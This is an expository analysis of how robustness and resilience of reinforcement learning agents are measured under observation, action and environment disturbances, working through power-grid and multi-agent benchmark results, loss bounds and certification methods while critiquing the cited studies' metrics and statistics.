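$$\cos(s', s) = \frac{\sum_i s'_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s'_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

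A value of 1 means that the two vectors have the same proportions, but they may not be equal, since doubling every number in one vector leaves the similarity at 1.

Small but dangerous changes barely affect this measure because large flows dominate the calculation, even though the loading of a small line can determine whether the grid survives. Suppose three lines carry 100, 80 and 20 megawatts in the reference run and 95, 80 and 25 in the disturbed run. The cosine similarity is 0.999. But if the third line has a limit of 22 megawatts, its loading has risen from 0.91 to 1.14, so it is overloaded.

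In the study's plotted example, the learned source causes a large drop in similarity around step 380, and the grid returns exactly to its reference state in about 20 steps, or less than two hours. A smaller drop begins after step 510, and similarity takes about 200 steps, or 17 hours, to get close to 1 again. The depth of a drop therefore didn't predict how long it lasted. Perhaps the agent soon had a reason to reverse the first change but not the second, although the graph alone isn't enough to confirm this.

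The grid-state averages use the same timing rule as the reward averages. "Largest gap" is the greatest departure from the reference state, and "smallest gap" is the smallest departure after that.

| Source | Degradation time (steps) | Restoration time (steps) | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Drops per 1,000 steps | Area per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 257 | 331 | 3.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 7.62 |
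| Random, 40% | 257 | 339 | 3.27 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 9.83 |
| Random, 60% | 202 | 321 | 3.38 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 11.45 |
| Random, 80% | 197 | 288 | 3.62 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 11.97 |
| Random, 100% | 190 | 304 | 3.78 | 1.23 | 1.79 | 13.45 |
| Gradient-based | 261 | 452 | 3.21 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 6.44 |
| Learned | 169 | 1,057 | 3.75 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 10.25 |

The paper doesn't give units for the gaps. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so the gap from a perfect score can't exceed 2, and values above 3 must be on another scale. If they are percentages, the similarity fell to about 0.96 or 0.97 at its worst and then returned to about 0.99.

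Two of these measures, the number of drops and the area, work well for random faults. Both rise at every setting as the source becomes more active, the number of drops from 1.00 to 1.79 and the area from 7.62 to 13.45. The reward measures show no such order. This makes sense because a changed action directly alters the grid's configuration but may not affect the reward. However, neither the number of drops nor the area reflects the collapse under the learned source, which scores lower on both than the random source at 60%.

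Under the learned source, the grid state takes 1,057 steps to recover, while the reward takes 518. The 1,057 steps, more than three and a half days, are the longest recovery time in either table. With every other source, the grid state recovers sooner than the reward.

The agent's design could explain part of the delay. It leaves substations alone while the grid is quiet, so it may not correct an unnecessary change to one. The grid could then stay in the wrong configuration for days while the agent earns a normal reward. This doesn't explain why the delay appears only under the learned source.

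The figure of 1,057 also conflicts with the others in its row. Under the learned source, an average drop takes 169 steps to reach its lowest point and 1,057 to recover, or 1,226 in total. At 1.04 drops per 1,000 steps, drops would take up 1,275 of every 1,000 steps. That is impossible if the drops in a run follow one another, but averaging each measure over runs of very different lengths, as Tjhay and colleagues apparently did, can produce such a result.

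Suppose one run lasts 500 steps and contains a single drop of 200 steps, while another lasts 8,000 steps and contains two drops of 3,000 steps each. The runs have 2 and 0.25 drops per 1,000 steps, an average of 1.125. Their drops last 200 and 3,000 steps, an average of 1,600. Multiplying the averages gives 1,800 steps out of every 1,000, which is impossible, even though neither run is unusual. This happens because the short run contributes most of the average rate and the long run most of the average duration.

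The 1,057 steps may therefore describe mainly the few runs that lasted long enough for a slow recovery. In many runs, a blackout probably came before the agent could restore the grid, so the figure doesn't show that the agent typically needs three and a half days to recover from an attack by the learned source.

### Recovery as a return to an acceptable level

Another approach is to set a condition for recovery in advance and record when the agent first meets it. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) defines recovery time this way for groups of agents that communicate over a network. The recovery time is infinite if the condition is never met again.

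Alshammari and Bennis also measure durability, which is how long the condition holds once it has returned. A group passes their test if it recovers within α steps and then stays recovered for at least β steps, so a brief lucky moment doesn't count as a recovery. They apply the test twice, first to whether all the agents know what has changed and then to whether they all act on it in the best way.

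Adapted to a reward curve, the rule needs a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable gap to the reference run. The clock starts when the gap first exceeds δ and stops at the beginning of the first stretch of β steps in which the gap stays within δ:

$$t_{out} = \min\{t \ge t_0 : \Delta R_t > \delta\}$$

$$t_{back} = \min\{t > t_{out} : \Delta R_u \le \delta \ \text{ for } u = t, \dots, t + \beta - 1\}$$

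The recovery time is t_back − t_out. Measuring it from the onset of the disturbance would be a mistake when performance declines gradually, because the agent is still within the tolerance at first and would seem to have recovered immediately.

Suppose the people in the thermostat's room accept a loss of up to 2 points, meaning a room up to two degrees too cold. The gap exceeds 2 at step 3 and is back to 2 at step 8, so the recovery takes 5 steps. If they accept only half a point, the gap is too large from step 1 until step 11, so the recovery takes 10 steps. Because the recovery time depends on the tolerance, a tester should choose the tolerance before seeing the curves.

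This rule deals with both weaknesses of the extreme points. If two curves differ only by noise smaller than δ, the agent never leaves the acceptable range and the tester records no drop. If a run ends in a blackout, its recovery time is infinite, so the failure stays in the data, but an ordinary average can no longer summarize the results. Tjhay and colleagues in effect used this rule when they read their graph of the grid state, since the 20 and 200 steps are how long the similarity took to return to 1 or close to it.

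A threshold doesn't solve every problem, as the experiment by Alshammari and Bennis illustrates. Their agents repeatedly choose among 16 options with different average payoffs. At step 1,400 of 2,500, the payoffs change and a different option becomes the best. These agents keep learning, unlike the one on the power grid. The researchers measured how long the average reward took to return to its steady level, within a small tolerance. With ten agents connected in a ring, the results were:

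| Method | Recovery time (steps) | Average reward after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn independently | 1,100 | 0.95 |
| Agents share what they have learned | 600 | 1.20 |
| Agents also test for changes and announce them | 160 | 1.22 |

The 1,100-step recovery time for independent agents equals the number of steps left in the run after the change, and it is the same for groups of 150 and 300. These agents may therefore not have fully recovered when the run ended, in which case their true recovery time is unknown and could be infinite. At the end they earned only 0.95 per step, compared with about 1.2 for the others. If recovery is measured against each method's own steady level, as the description suggests, one method can "recover" to a level that would count as failure for another. Comparing agents requires the same threshold for all of them.

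The length of the run also limits how much durability a test can measure. In the main experiment, the agents had up to 550 steps to recognize the change and then had to keep the correct belief for 600. Checking both conditions can take 1,150 steps, but the run continued for only 1,100 after the change, so a group that recovered just before the deadline would not have had time to pass.

Alshammari and Bennis also found that when they required more evidence before the agents accepted that the payoffs had changed, the agents took longer to recover but kept their new belief for longer. A tester who reports only the recovery time would favour agents that change their beliefs too readily.

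For a power grid, someone still has to decide what level is acceptable. It could be defined by the share of scheduled demand that consumers receive, which Zhao and colleagues calculate at every step, or by whether every line stays within its thermal limit. The second option is closer to the agent's job and would reveal the overloaded line that cosine similarity missed. Tjhay and colleagues plan to set thresholds for their metrics with the people who would decide whether to certify an agent as safe. CORDIS reports that AI4REALNET, the project behind their study, has since defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI systems, and uses programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks to test robustness and resilience.

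## How changed actions, lost reward and recovery are connected

When a disturbance changes an agent's actions, the agent may lose no reward or all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The loss depends on how much harm each changed action does, which depends largely on whether the agent can recover from it. A small invented example separates these effects, and a theorem then connects them.

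### Four agents under the same disturbance

Four agents each run for 100 steps. An agent earns 1 point per step while the system it controls is in its normal state and 0 while the system is degraded. A disturbance alters the observations from step 21 to step 40. In the reference run, every agent earns 100 points.

Agent A chooses the same actions it would have chosen without the disturbance. Agent B changes one action, at step 40, and the system never returns to normal. Agent C changes its action at all 20 disturbed steps and keeps the system degraded throughout, but the system is back to normal at step 41. Agent D also changes 20 actions, but the new actions work as well as the originals.

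| Measure | A | B | C | D | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 | A, B, then C and D |
| Loss during | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 | A and D, B, C |
| Loss after | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | A, C and D, then B |
| Total loss | 0 | 61 | 20 | 0 | A and D, C, B |
| Recovery time (steps) | no drop | never | 20 | no drop | C, B |

Agent B has the second-best stability score but the largest total loss. If the tester had stopped the run when the disturbance ended, agent B would have lost 1 point and agent C 20, so agent B would have looked much safer. Agents C and D have the same number of changed actions, but agent C lost a fifth of its reward and agent D lost none.

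On average, agent B lost 61 points per changed action, agent C lost 1 and agent D lost 0. A stability metric does not measure this loss per change.

### Adding up the cost of each change

The performance-difference lemma makes the same calculation for any agent. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002). It uses the quantity Q^π(s, a), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on. If π is the undisturbed policy and π̃ is the same policy acting on disturbed observations, the expected loss is

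$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_a \big(\pi(a|s_t) - \tilde\pi(a|s_t)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s_t, a)\right]$$

*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves an equivalent formula for runs of fixed length without discounting. The proof extends the disturbance one step at a time. Suppose the agent acts on disturbed observations for the first 30 steps and on true ones afterwards. Disturbing step 31 as well changes the expected return only through what the agent does differently at that step. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the difference in expected return between an undisturbed run and a fully disturbed one.

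The loss from each mistake includes its effect on later rewards, assuming the agent acts on true observations from the next step onward. Agent B's entire 61-point loss is therefore attributed to its one mistake at step 40. Each of agent C's mistakes accounts for a loss of only 1 point, because the system would have returned to normal at the next step if the disturbance had ended after that mistake.

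If an agent always picks the same action in the same situation and γ = 1, the lemma limits the expected loss to the expected number of changed actions multiplied by the largest loss that any one change can cause. This explains how the learned source could change roughly half as many of the power-grid agent's actions as random faults did and still do far more damage, because its average change must have caused a much larger loss.

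### A limit on the loss

Some policies choose at random, so a disturbance may shift the probabilities without clearly changing any one action. Total variation distance measures the shift. It is half the sum of the changes in probability over all actions:

$$D_{TV}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a|s) - \tilde\pi(a|s)\big|$$

If a thermostat turns the heater on with 90% probability given the true reading and 89% given the false one, the distance is 0.01. TV is the largest such distance across all states.

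If every reward lies between 0 and R, no return can exceed R + γR + γ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−γ). Two actions in the same state therefore can't differ in Q by more than R/(1−γ). Moving a share TV of the probability from the best action to the worst costs at most TV × R/(1−γ) at one step. Summing over all steps, with the discount, multiplies this by another 1/(1−γ):

$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{TV \cdot R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

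The limit is uninformative once TV reaches 1−γ, because it is then at least R/(1−γ), the most an agent can lose. At γ = 0.99, a disturbance that shifts 1% of the probability is enough to reach this point. If an agent never chooses at random, the distance is 1 in any state where its action changes, so a single change anywhere makes this limit useless, and the limit based on counting changes is better.

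### The original theorem and a missing factor

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give a limit of this kind for what they call a state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They add an adversary that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s), such as all readings within half a degree of the true temperature. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on the true state and that action.

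Their theorem limits the loss under the strongest adversary to α × TV, where

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max|R|$$

Here max|R| is the largest absolute value of the reward. Rewards may be negative, so their range can be twice max|R|, which accounts for the factor of 2. But the proof, which builds on a theorem by Achiam and colleagues, omits a factor of 1/(1−γ) from one term. Restoring it gives 2 max|R|/(1−γ)².

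At γ = 0.99, the two constants are 19,802 and 20,000 times max|R|, a difference of 1%. The percentage difference is larger at low values of γ, where the published limit can fail. Suppose a system earns R per step until the agent takes a wrong action, and −R from then on. If the disturbance has a 1% chance of causing a wrong action at each step and γ = 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.079R, but the published limit is only 0.06R. For rewards between 0 and R, the published limit still holds but is looser than necessary, by a factor of about two at γ = 0.99.

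The error doesn't undermine how Zhang and colleagues used the theorem in practice. During training, they penalized policies whose choices change when the observation changes slightly, and they report much better results under strong attacks. Their tests covered 10 environments.

They also give an example that shows the danger of pursuing stability alone. In a problem with three states, the best ordinary policy earns nothing if an adversary swaps the states it observes. A policy that chooses at random earns half the maximum, whatever it observes. Its choices don't depend on the observations, so an adversary can't disturb them. Its TV is therefore 0, even though it is a poor policy when there is no adversary.

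### Why the limit is too pessimistic

The formula TV × R/(1−γ)² counts some losses more than once. If a wrong action destroys the system, the agent can't destroy it again at the next step, but the formula adds the full loss again at every step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, remove this double counting. They compare one policy in two slightly different environments and keep track of how much the two sets of possible states still overlap. The same reasoning applies to a disturbed policy, since it also alters the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Translated to that case, their limit on the share of the maximum value that the agent can lose is

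$$\frac{TV}{1-\gamma + \gamma \cdot TV}$$

At γ = 0.99 and TV = 0.01, the agent can lose at most about 50% of its value, whereas the simpler formula allowed a loss of 100%. No general formula based only on γ, TV and the range of rewards can give a tighter bound, because one system loses exactly this much. In that system, the agent earns R per step until it takes a wrong action, and 0 forever after. A 1% shift in the agent's choices can therefore halve its value, but only if a mistake is permanent.

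### How recovery lowers the limit

Suppose that replacing one action with another never costs more than m steps' worth of reward, because the agent then gets back to where it would have been. The largest difference in Q is now mR, and the limit becomes

$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{TV \cdot mR}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound is TV × m as a share of the maximum value. With γ = 0.99, TV = 0.01 and m = 5, the agent can lose at most 5%, compared with 100% under the first formula.

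| TV (γ = 0.99) | First formula | Lobel and Parr's limit | Recovery with m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.05 | no information | 84% | 25% |
| 0.2 | no information | 96% | no information |

Halving either TV or m halves the limit on the loss, so an engineer can reduce the possible loss by making the agent's choices steadier, which lowers TV, or by making its mistakes easier to undo, which lowers m.

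Similar results are well known in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. The undisturbed policy corresponds to the expert, and the disturbed policy to the imperfect copy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define a recoverability parameter as the most reward that one departure from the expert's action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) illustrates the extremes with two toy problems. In LOOP the expert recovers in one step, and in CLIFF it never recovers. Agent C's situation resembles LOOP, and agent B's resembles CLIFF.

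*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows how the loss grows when a learner errs at a rate ε over T steps. If the expert can recover in k steps, the loss can stay on the order of kTε, but without recovery it can reach the order of T²ε. For T = 100, ε = 0.01 and k = 5, these come to 5 points with recovery and 100 without, ignoring constant factors.

The lower figure holds only if the algorithm corrects the learner in the states the learner itself reaches. A learner that trains only on the expert's states can lose on the order of T²ε even when recovery takes a single step. A tester therefore has to count changed actions in the disturbed run. A tester who replays the states of the reference run instead may find only one changed action, even though the disturbed agent has left those states and makes a mistake at every step.

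The number m must also be a worst case. If an agent recovers within 5 steps from almost every mistake, but one mistake in one rare state is permanent, then m is 100 at γ = 0.99 and the formula offers no improvement. An average restoration time, like those for the power-grid agent, therefore cannot replace m.

According to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), it is still unclear whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner can't fully copy the expert. This is less of a concern for a disturbed agent, because it returns to its undisturbed policy when the disturbance ends.

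### Measuring the cost of a mistake

Researchers can use a simulator to estimate how much reward an agent loses by making a mistake at a particular moment. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) save the state at step t, replace the agent's next n actions with random ones, and then let the policy resume. They call the average reward lost over many trials true criticality. When n = 1, true criticality is close to the loss in the lemma.

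True criticality is an average over random actions, including the action the agent would have chosen anyway. If an agent has two actions and the wrong one lowers the reward by 60 points, the true criticality is 30. A tester who needs m should try each action separately and take the largest loss.

The trial must also run long enough to include the recovery. Grushin and colleagues calculate that, if the expected loss is the same at every step, a trial that stops after h steps misses a fraction γ^h of the discounted loss. At γ = 0.99, a trial needs 459 steps to miss no more than 1%. The assumption of constant loss fits a permanent failure fairly well, but a shorter trial is enough if the agent recovers quickly.

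The moments when changed actions lose the most reward can be rare. Grushin and colleagues define a safety margin as the number of random actions an agent can take while its expected loss stays, with high confidence, within a chosen tolerance. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. A disturbance that misses those moments will make the agent look robust.

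### Why a small loss doesn't imply few changes

If an agent changes few actions and loses little reward while recovering, its overall loss is guaranteed to be small, but a small loss does not guarantee both. Agent D changed 20 actions and lost no reward. Grushin and colleagues give the example of Pong, where the paddle's direction may not matter when the ball is far away, because the agent has plenty of time to correct the paddle's position. In the lemma, the two actions have equal Q-values, so any amount of probability can move between them without loss of reward.

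The effects of changed actions on reward can also cancel out. Trained policies are rarely optimal, so a disturbance sometimes leads the agent to a better action than it would otherwise have chosen. If ten changes lose 3 points each and ten others gain 3 points each, the total loss is zero. The disturbance still caused ten harmful changes, and a slightly different one might cause only harmful changes.

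### Certified limits for a particular agent

The formulas above are loose because they hold for any agent, and TV is hard to check in every state of a large problem. An attack causes a real loss but may underestimate the worst case, since a better attack might cause more. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the strongest adversary against a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary earns whatever the agent loses, but in a large problem, training may not find that adversary. A certified limit guarantees a minimum return against every disturbance up to a stated size.

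Most methods for certifying the return rely on smoothing. The operator deliberately adds random noise to every observation before the agent receives it. A small false shift is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can alter the probability of any outcome only slightly. If the smoothed agent earns at least C points with probability P when undisturbed, then under any disturbance of total size ε it still does so with probability at least

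$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(P) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes how to combine such probabilities for many values of C into a limit on the expected return.

Suppose an agent earns at least 150 points in 95% of runs with noise of σ = 0.2. A disturbance of 0.01 at each of 100 steps has a total size of 0.1, because the total is the square root of the summed squares. By the formula, the agent still earns at least 150 points in at least 87% of runs under this disturbance, so its expected return is at least 131 points if returns are never negative. If the disturbance lasts 400 steps, its total size doubles and the guarantee falls to 74%. A tester who estimates the 95% from a sample of runs must also allow for sampling error.

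This method uses the return of whole runs, so it doesn't require counting changed actions or estimating m. An agent that recovers quickly earns a higher return and gets a better guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed agent, which always acts on noisy observations and may perform worse as a result. The guarantee also doesn't separate the reward lost during the disturbance from the reward lost afterwards.

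An expected return can hide a rare disaster. If agent B's mistake happened in one run out of ten, its average return would be 93.9 points, the same as that of an agent that earned 93.9 every time. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalizes such variation:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right]$$

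Here X is the return, and a negative β represents risk aversion. With β = −0.1, the steady agent still scores 93.9, while agent B scores about 62.

Li, Panda and Xiang found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised their certified limits, especially for larger disturbances. Too much risk aversion lowered the limits because it made the policies overly cautious.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts with a chosen loss threshold and looks for the largest change in an agent's sensors that keeps the loss below it. This suits an operator who knows what loss is acceptable. The operator can likewise solve the recovery formula for the largest acceptable TV, which is 0.01 if m is 5 and the acceptable loss is 5%.

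### The smallest error that changes an action

CLEVER-Q, a score that Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, measures how large an error in the observation must be before the agent's action can change. It applies to agents that estimate Q for every action and choose the highest. For each alternative action a, let g_a be the gap between the best value of Q and that of a, and let L_a be the fastest rate at which the gap can change as the observation changes. The action is certain to stay the same for any error up to

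$$\beta_L = \min_a \frac{g_a}{L_a}$$

If a thermostat assigns a value of 50 to "on" and 47 to "off", and the gap can shrink by at most 2 per degree of sensor error, an error below 1.5 degrees won't change its choice. In practice, Yang and colleagues estimate that maximum rate statistically, so the score doesn't carry the same guarantee as the theorem.

They pair it with a matching rate, the share of steps at which the agent chooses the same action as it would have with clean observations. They tested a standard agent, DQN, and their own, CIQ, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. During training, CIQ also received labels showing which observations were disturbed. The results under an adversarial disturbance were:

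| Chance of disturbance | DQN matching rate | DQN CLEVER-Q | CIQ matching rate | CIQ CLEVER-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.2% | 0.169 | 99.5% | 0.248 |
| 20% | 9.7% | 0.171 | 98.5% | 0.236 |
| 30% | 1.2% | 0.052 | 98.1% | 0.230 |

Between the 10% and 20% settings, DQN's matching rate fell sharply while its CLEVER-Q score hardly changed, so the score is a poor guide to how often actions change. The matching rates are also odd, because if 20% of observations are disturbed and each action depends only on the latest observation, at least about 80% of actions should match. Either the actions depended on a long history of observations, or the rate was calculated mainly over disturbed states.

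Yang and colleagues define resilience as the ability to withstand interference and then to recover and adapt. They describe the two measures together as a comprehensive assessment of resilience, but both are stability metrics, and neither includes reward or recovery time. In the four-agent example, agent B would have a matching rate of 99%, and agents C and D would each have 80%.

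## Cooperating agents under thirteen kinds of disturbance

A disturbance to one agent in a team can lower the reward of all. If one of two drones flying together misjudges its position, both may crash. Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) trained teams of agents on 18 tasks and tested them under 13 kinds of disturbance. They found that a team that copes with one kind may fail under another, and that a team can be robust without being resilient, or the reverse. Some of these findings have stronger support than others, and their resilience score partly measures robustness.

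### Two returns from two runs

The agents in each team share one reward, but each chooses its actions based on its own observations. Li and colleagues define robustness as the return the team can expect while a disturbance u acts on it:

$$J^{robust}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid u \sim U,\ s_0 \sim \rho_0,\ \pi \text{ disturbed by } u\,\right]$$

Here G is the discounted return of a run, π is the team's joint policy, U is the set of possible disturbances, and ρ₀ is the distribution of ordinary starting states. For resilience, the team starts in a state s_u that a disturbance has produced, and nothing disturbs it from then on:

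$$J^{resilience}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid u \sim U,\ s_0 = s_u,\ \pi \text{ undisturbed}\,\right]$$

This version restarts the step count at the beginning of the second run. The published formula continues the count from the step at which the state occurred, so it would discount the same recovery more heavily if the recovery came later.

Neither formula subtracts the return of a reference run, so a high score doesn't imply a small drop in return. A team whose return falls from 100 to 60 scores higher on robustness than a team that earns 50 with or without the disturbance.

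### The tasks and the disturbances

In six of the tasks, two simulated robot hands push a block, swing a cup or throw an object to each other. In another six, quadrotors (drones with four rotors) fly in formation, avoid obstacles or swap places. In three voltage-control tasks, teams of 6, 22 or 38 agents adjust solar inverters to keep a local power grid within its voltage limits. The last three are traffic tasks, one with signals on a five-by-five grid of junctions and two with vehicles following a leader.

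Li and colleagues describe the traffic tasks as built from real-world data, but they left out the one task modelled on a real road network (28 intersections in Monaco) because its agents don't all have the same kinds of observations and actions.

| Target | Sources of disturbance | Agents affected | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, gradient-based attack, learned attack | All (strength 0.1) or one (strength 0.2) | 6 |
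| Actions | Random actions, worst action at each step, learned harmful policy | All (strength 0.1) or one (strength 0.2) | 6 |
| Surroundings | Changed conditions, such as more obstacles or higher demand | All | 1 |

For actions, the strength is the probability that the disturbance replaces the agent's own choice. The appendix gives a different figure for one case, with a single agent following the learned harmful policy 100% of the time instead of 20%, which would be a far more severe test.

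The gradient-based attack on observations searches for the noise that most changes an agent's action probabilities. It therefore targets what a stability metric measures rather than the reward.

Li and colleagues disturbed the environment by running each team under 50 randomly chosen sets of conditions. They recorded the worst result, although their definition of robustness calls for an average. Some of the conditions also change the reward formula or the length of the run. One, for example, multiplies the reward for rotating an object by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. A lower factor reduces the return even if the robot hands move exactly as before, so part of the measured loss may be unrelated to the team's behaviour.

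### How 82,620 experiments add up

Li and colleagues compared three training algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. They also compared hyperparameters, which are choices researchers make before training, such as the size of the neural network or the learning rate. They started from a default version and changed one of 15 hyperparameters at a time, which gave them 34 versions.

They trained each version with five seeds and evaluated it in 27 ways: once without a disturbance, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. Across 18 tasks and 34 versions, this comes to 82,620 experiments. These figures imply 3,060 trained teams, each tested 27 times.

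The calculation has no factor for the three algorithms. Li and colleagues give the same product in their conference slides, again without explaining how the 34 versions relate to the algorithms.

### Ordinary performance as a guide to robustness

Teams with a higher ordinary return also tended to score higher on robustness and resilience, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Li and colleagues report that the severity of a disturbance correlated with the strength of this link at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience (both p < 0.001).

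The definitions alone could produce this pattern. A team's robustness score is its ordinary return J minus its loss L. If the loss is unrelated to the ordinary return, the correlation between ordinary return and robustness is

$$\frac{\sigma_J}{\sqrt{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_L^2}}$$

where σ_J and σ_L are the standard deviations of the two quantities across teams. Suppose ordinary returns vary by 10 points. If a mild disturbance causes losses that vary by 2 points, the correlation is 0.98. If a severe one causes losses that vary by 20 points, it is 0.45. Good teams don't lose less than bad ones in either case.

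The finding is still useful to an engineer who expects only mild disturbances and cares about the final return, because raising ordinary performance will usually raise that return too. But it doesn't show that teams with higher ordinary performance withstand disturbances better. Testing that would require comparing how much return each team loses, or what share it keeps.

The pattern was also less clear for some kinds of disturbance. For disturbed actions, the correlation between severity and the strength of the link with robustness was only 0.37 (p = 0.19). It rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues removed MADDPG, but they did so after seeing that MADDPG didn't fit. For disturbed surroundings, the correlation was 0.99 but not statistically significant, as expected with only three data points, one per algorithm.

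MADDPG may be an exception because it adds random noise to its agents' actions throughout training, which gets them used to actions that go wrong. MAPPO and HAPPO performed better with disturbed observations. Overall, the three algorithms didn't differ significantly in robustness or resilience.

Differences between methods can also disappear under severe disturbance. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares MAPPO with a newer method, LEICA, when some of the team's actions are replaced with random ones. LEICA won significantly more often than MAPPO when the probability of replacement was 10% or 20%. At 40%, the win rates under familiar conditions were 30.1% for LEICA and 29.4% for MAPPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

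Training for robustness can also improve performance under ordinary conditions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports such improvements in several cases, and suggests that robust training reduces the errors that arise when each agent sees only part of the situation. For single agents, robust training often worsens ordinary performance because it makes them too cautious.

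### Whether robustness carries over to other disturbances

A team that withstands disturbed actions may not withstand disturbed observations. Li and colleagues compared how well the same teams did under each of the 13 disturbances and calculated the correlation for every pair. Correlations were higher between two disturbances of observations, or two of actions, than between disturbances of different kinds (observations, actions or surroundings). They were also higher when both disturbances affected the same number of agents (one or all).

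The study tests these differences with an analysis of variance. The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a larger F is stronger evidence of a difference. The first test uses 156 values, but 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs, so it apparently counts every pair twice. The second test uses 144 values, which matches a complete 12-by-12 table. Such a table also contains every pair twice, along with each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself.

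Doubling the data makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With half as many values and the same averages and spread, the results would be roughly:

| Comparison | Property | Published F | F with half the values | p with half the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, actions, surroundings | Robustness | 9.53 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Observations, actions, surroundings | Resilience | 14.51 | 7.1 | 0.002 |
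| One agent or all agents | Robustness | 4.36 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| One agent or all agents | Resilience | 7.00 | 3.5 | 0.07 |

The difference between observations, actions and surroundings remains significant after this correction, but the difference between one agent and all agents is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Even the corrected figures somewhat overstate the significance, because pairs that share a disturbance are not independent.

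Disturbances to a single agent were twice as strong as those to the whole team, so a difference in their effects could come from the strength, the number of agents disturbed, or both.

Li and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of disturbance are "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that the correlation is lower, not that it is zero. Their practical advice is still sound, since even with a moderate correlation a team can pass one test and fail another. They point to EIR-MAPPO, a method that trains teams to withstand disturbed actions but leaves them vulnerable to disturbed observations.

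Real faults can also occur together, but the study tests only one kind at a time. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, lets researchers disturb observations, actions, rewards and physical conditions separately or in any combination. Teams can also lose members. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train teams against disturbances that disrupt their coordination. They report better performance than earlier robust methods, even when some agents are missing.

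### Drones with one property but not the other

Two quadrotor examples show how a system can have either robustness or resilience without the other. Their headings are swapped in the appendix, so a reader who relies on the headings will get the opposite impression of each example.

In the resilient but non-robust example, two quadrotors fly toward separate goals while a gradient-based attack adds a little noise to their observations. They get close to their goals but can't hold their positions, because the constant errors push them away. Once the noise stops, they fly to their goals and stay there, much as they do in an undisturbed run.

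In the robust but non-resilient example, two quadrotors share a goal, and the disturbance adds more and larger obstacles. They still reach the goal, with minor collisions. Li and colleagues then start a new run from the state the disturbance produced, without the extra obstacles. The quadrotors now start closer to the goal than in the other runs. One of them accelerates too quickly, overshoots and has to turn back, and both then struggle to settle at the goal. This happens repeatedly.

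Li and colleagues attribute the failure to state aliasing, where two situations that require different actions look the same to the policy. The quadrotors had learned to accelerate toward a distant goal and did much the same when the goal was near.

The second example shows a real weakness, but "failure to recover" is an odd description of it. The quadrotors began the resilience test near the goal, apparently because they had coped well with the obstacles. They had little damage to recover from and failed because the starting position was unfamiliar. The example fits recovery less well than it fits Li and colleagues' own description of resilience as a practical form of generalization, the ability to perform well in new conditions.

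### What the resilience score leaves out

The resilience score doesn't include a recovery time. Suppose two teams normally earn 10 points per step and have 20 steps left after a disturbance. Team A earns nothing for five steps and then returns to normal. Team B earns 7.5 points at every step and never returns to normal. Both earn 150 points, so at γ = 1 they have the same resilience score.

The definition by Alshammari and Bennis would distinguish these teams, because under it the recovery time is infinite if the agents never act optimally again. However, optimality is defined by each agent's own objective and doesn't require the best joint behaviour, so a group could meet the definition while its members still coordinate badly.

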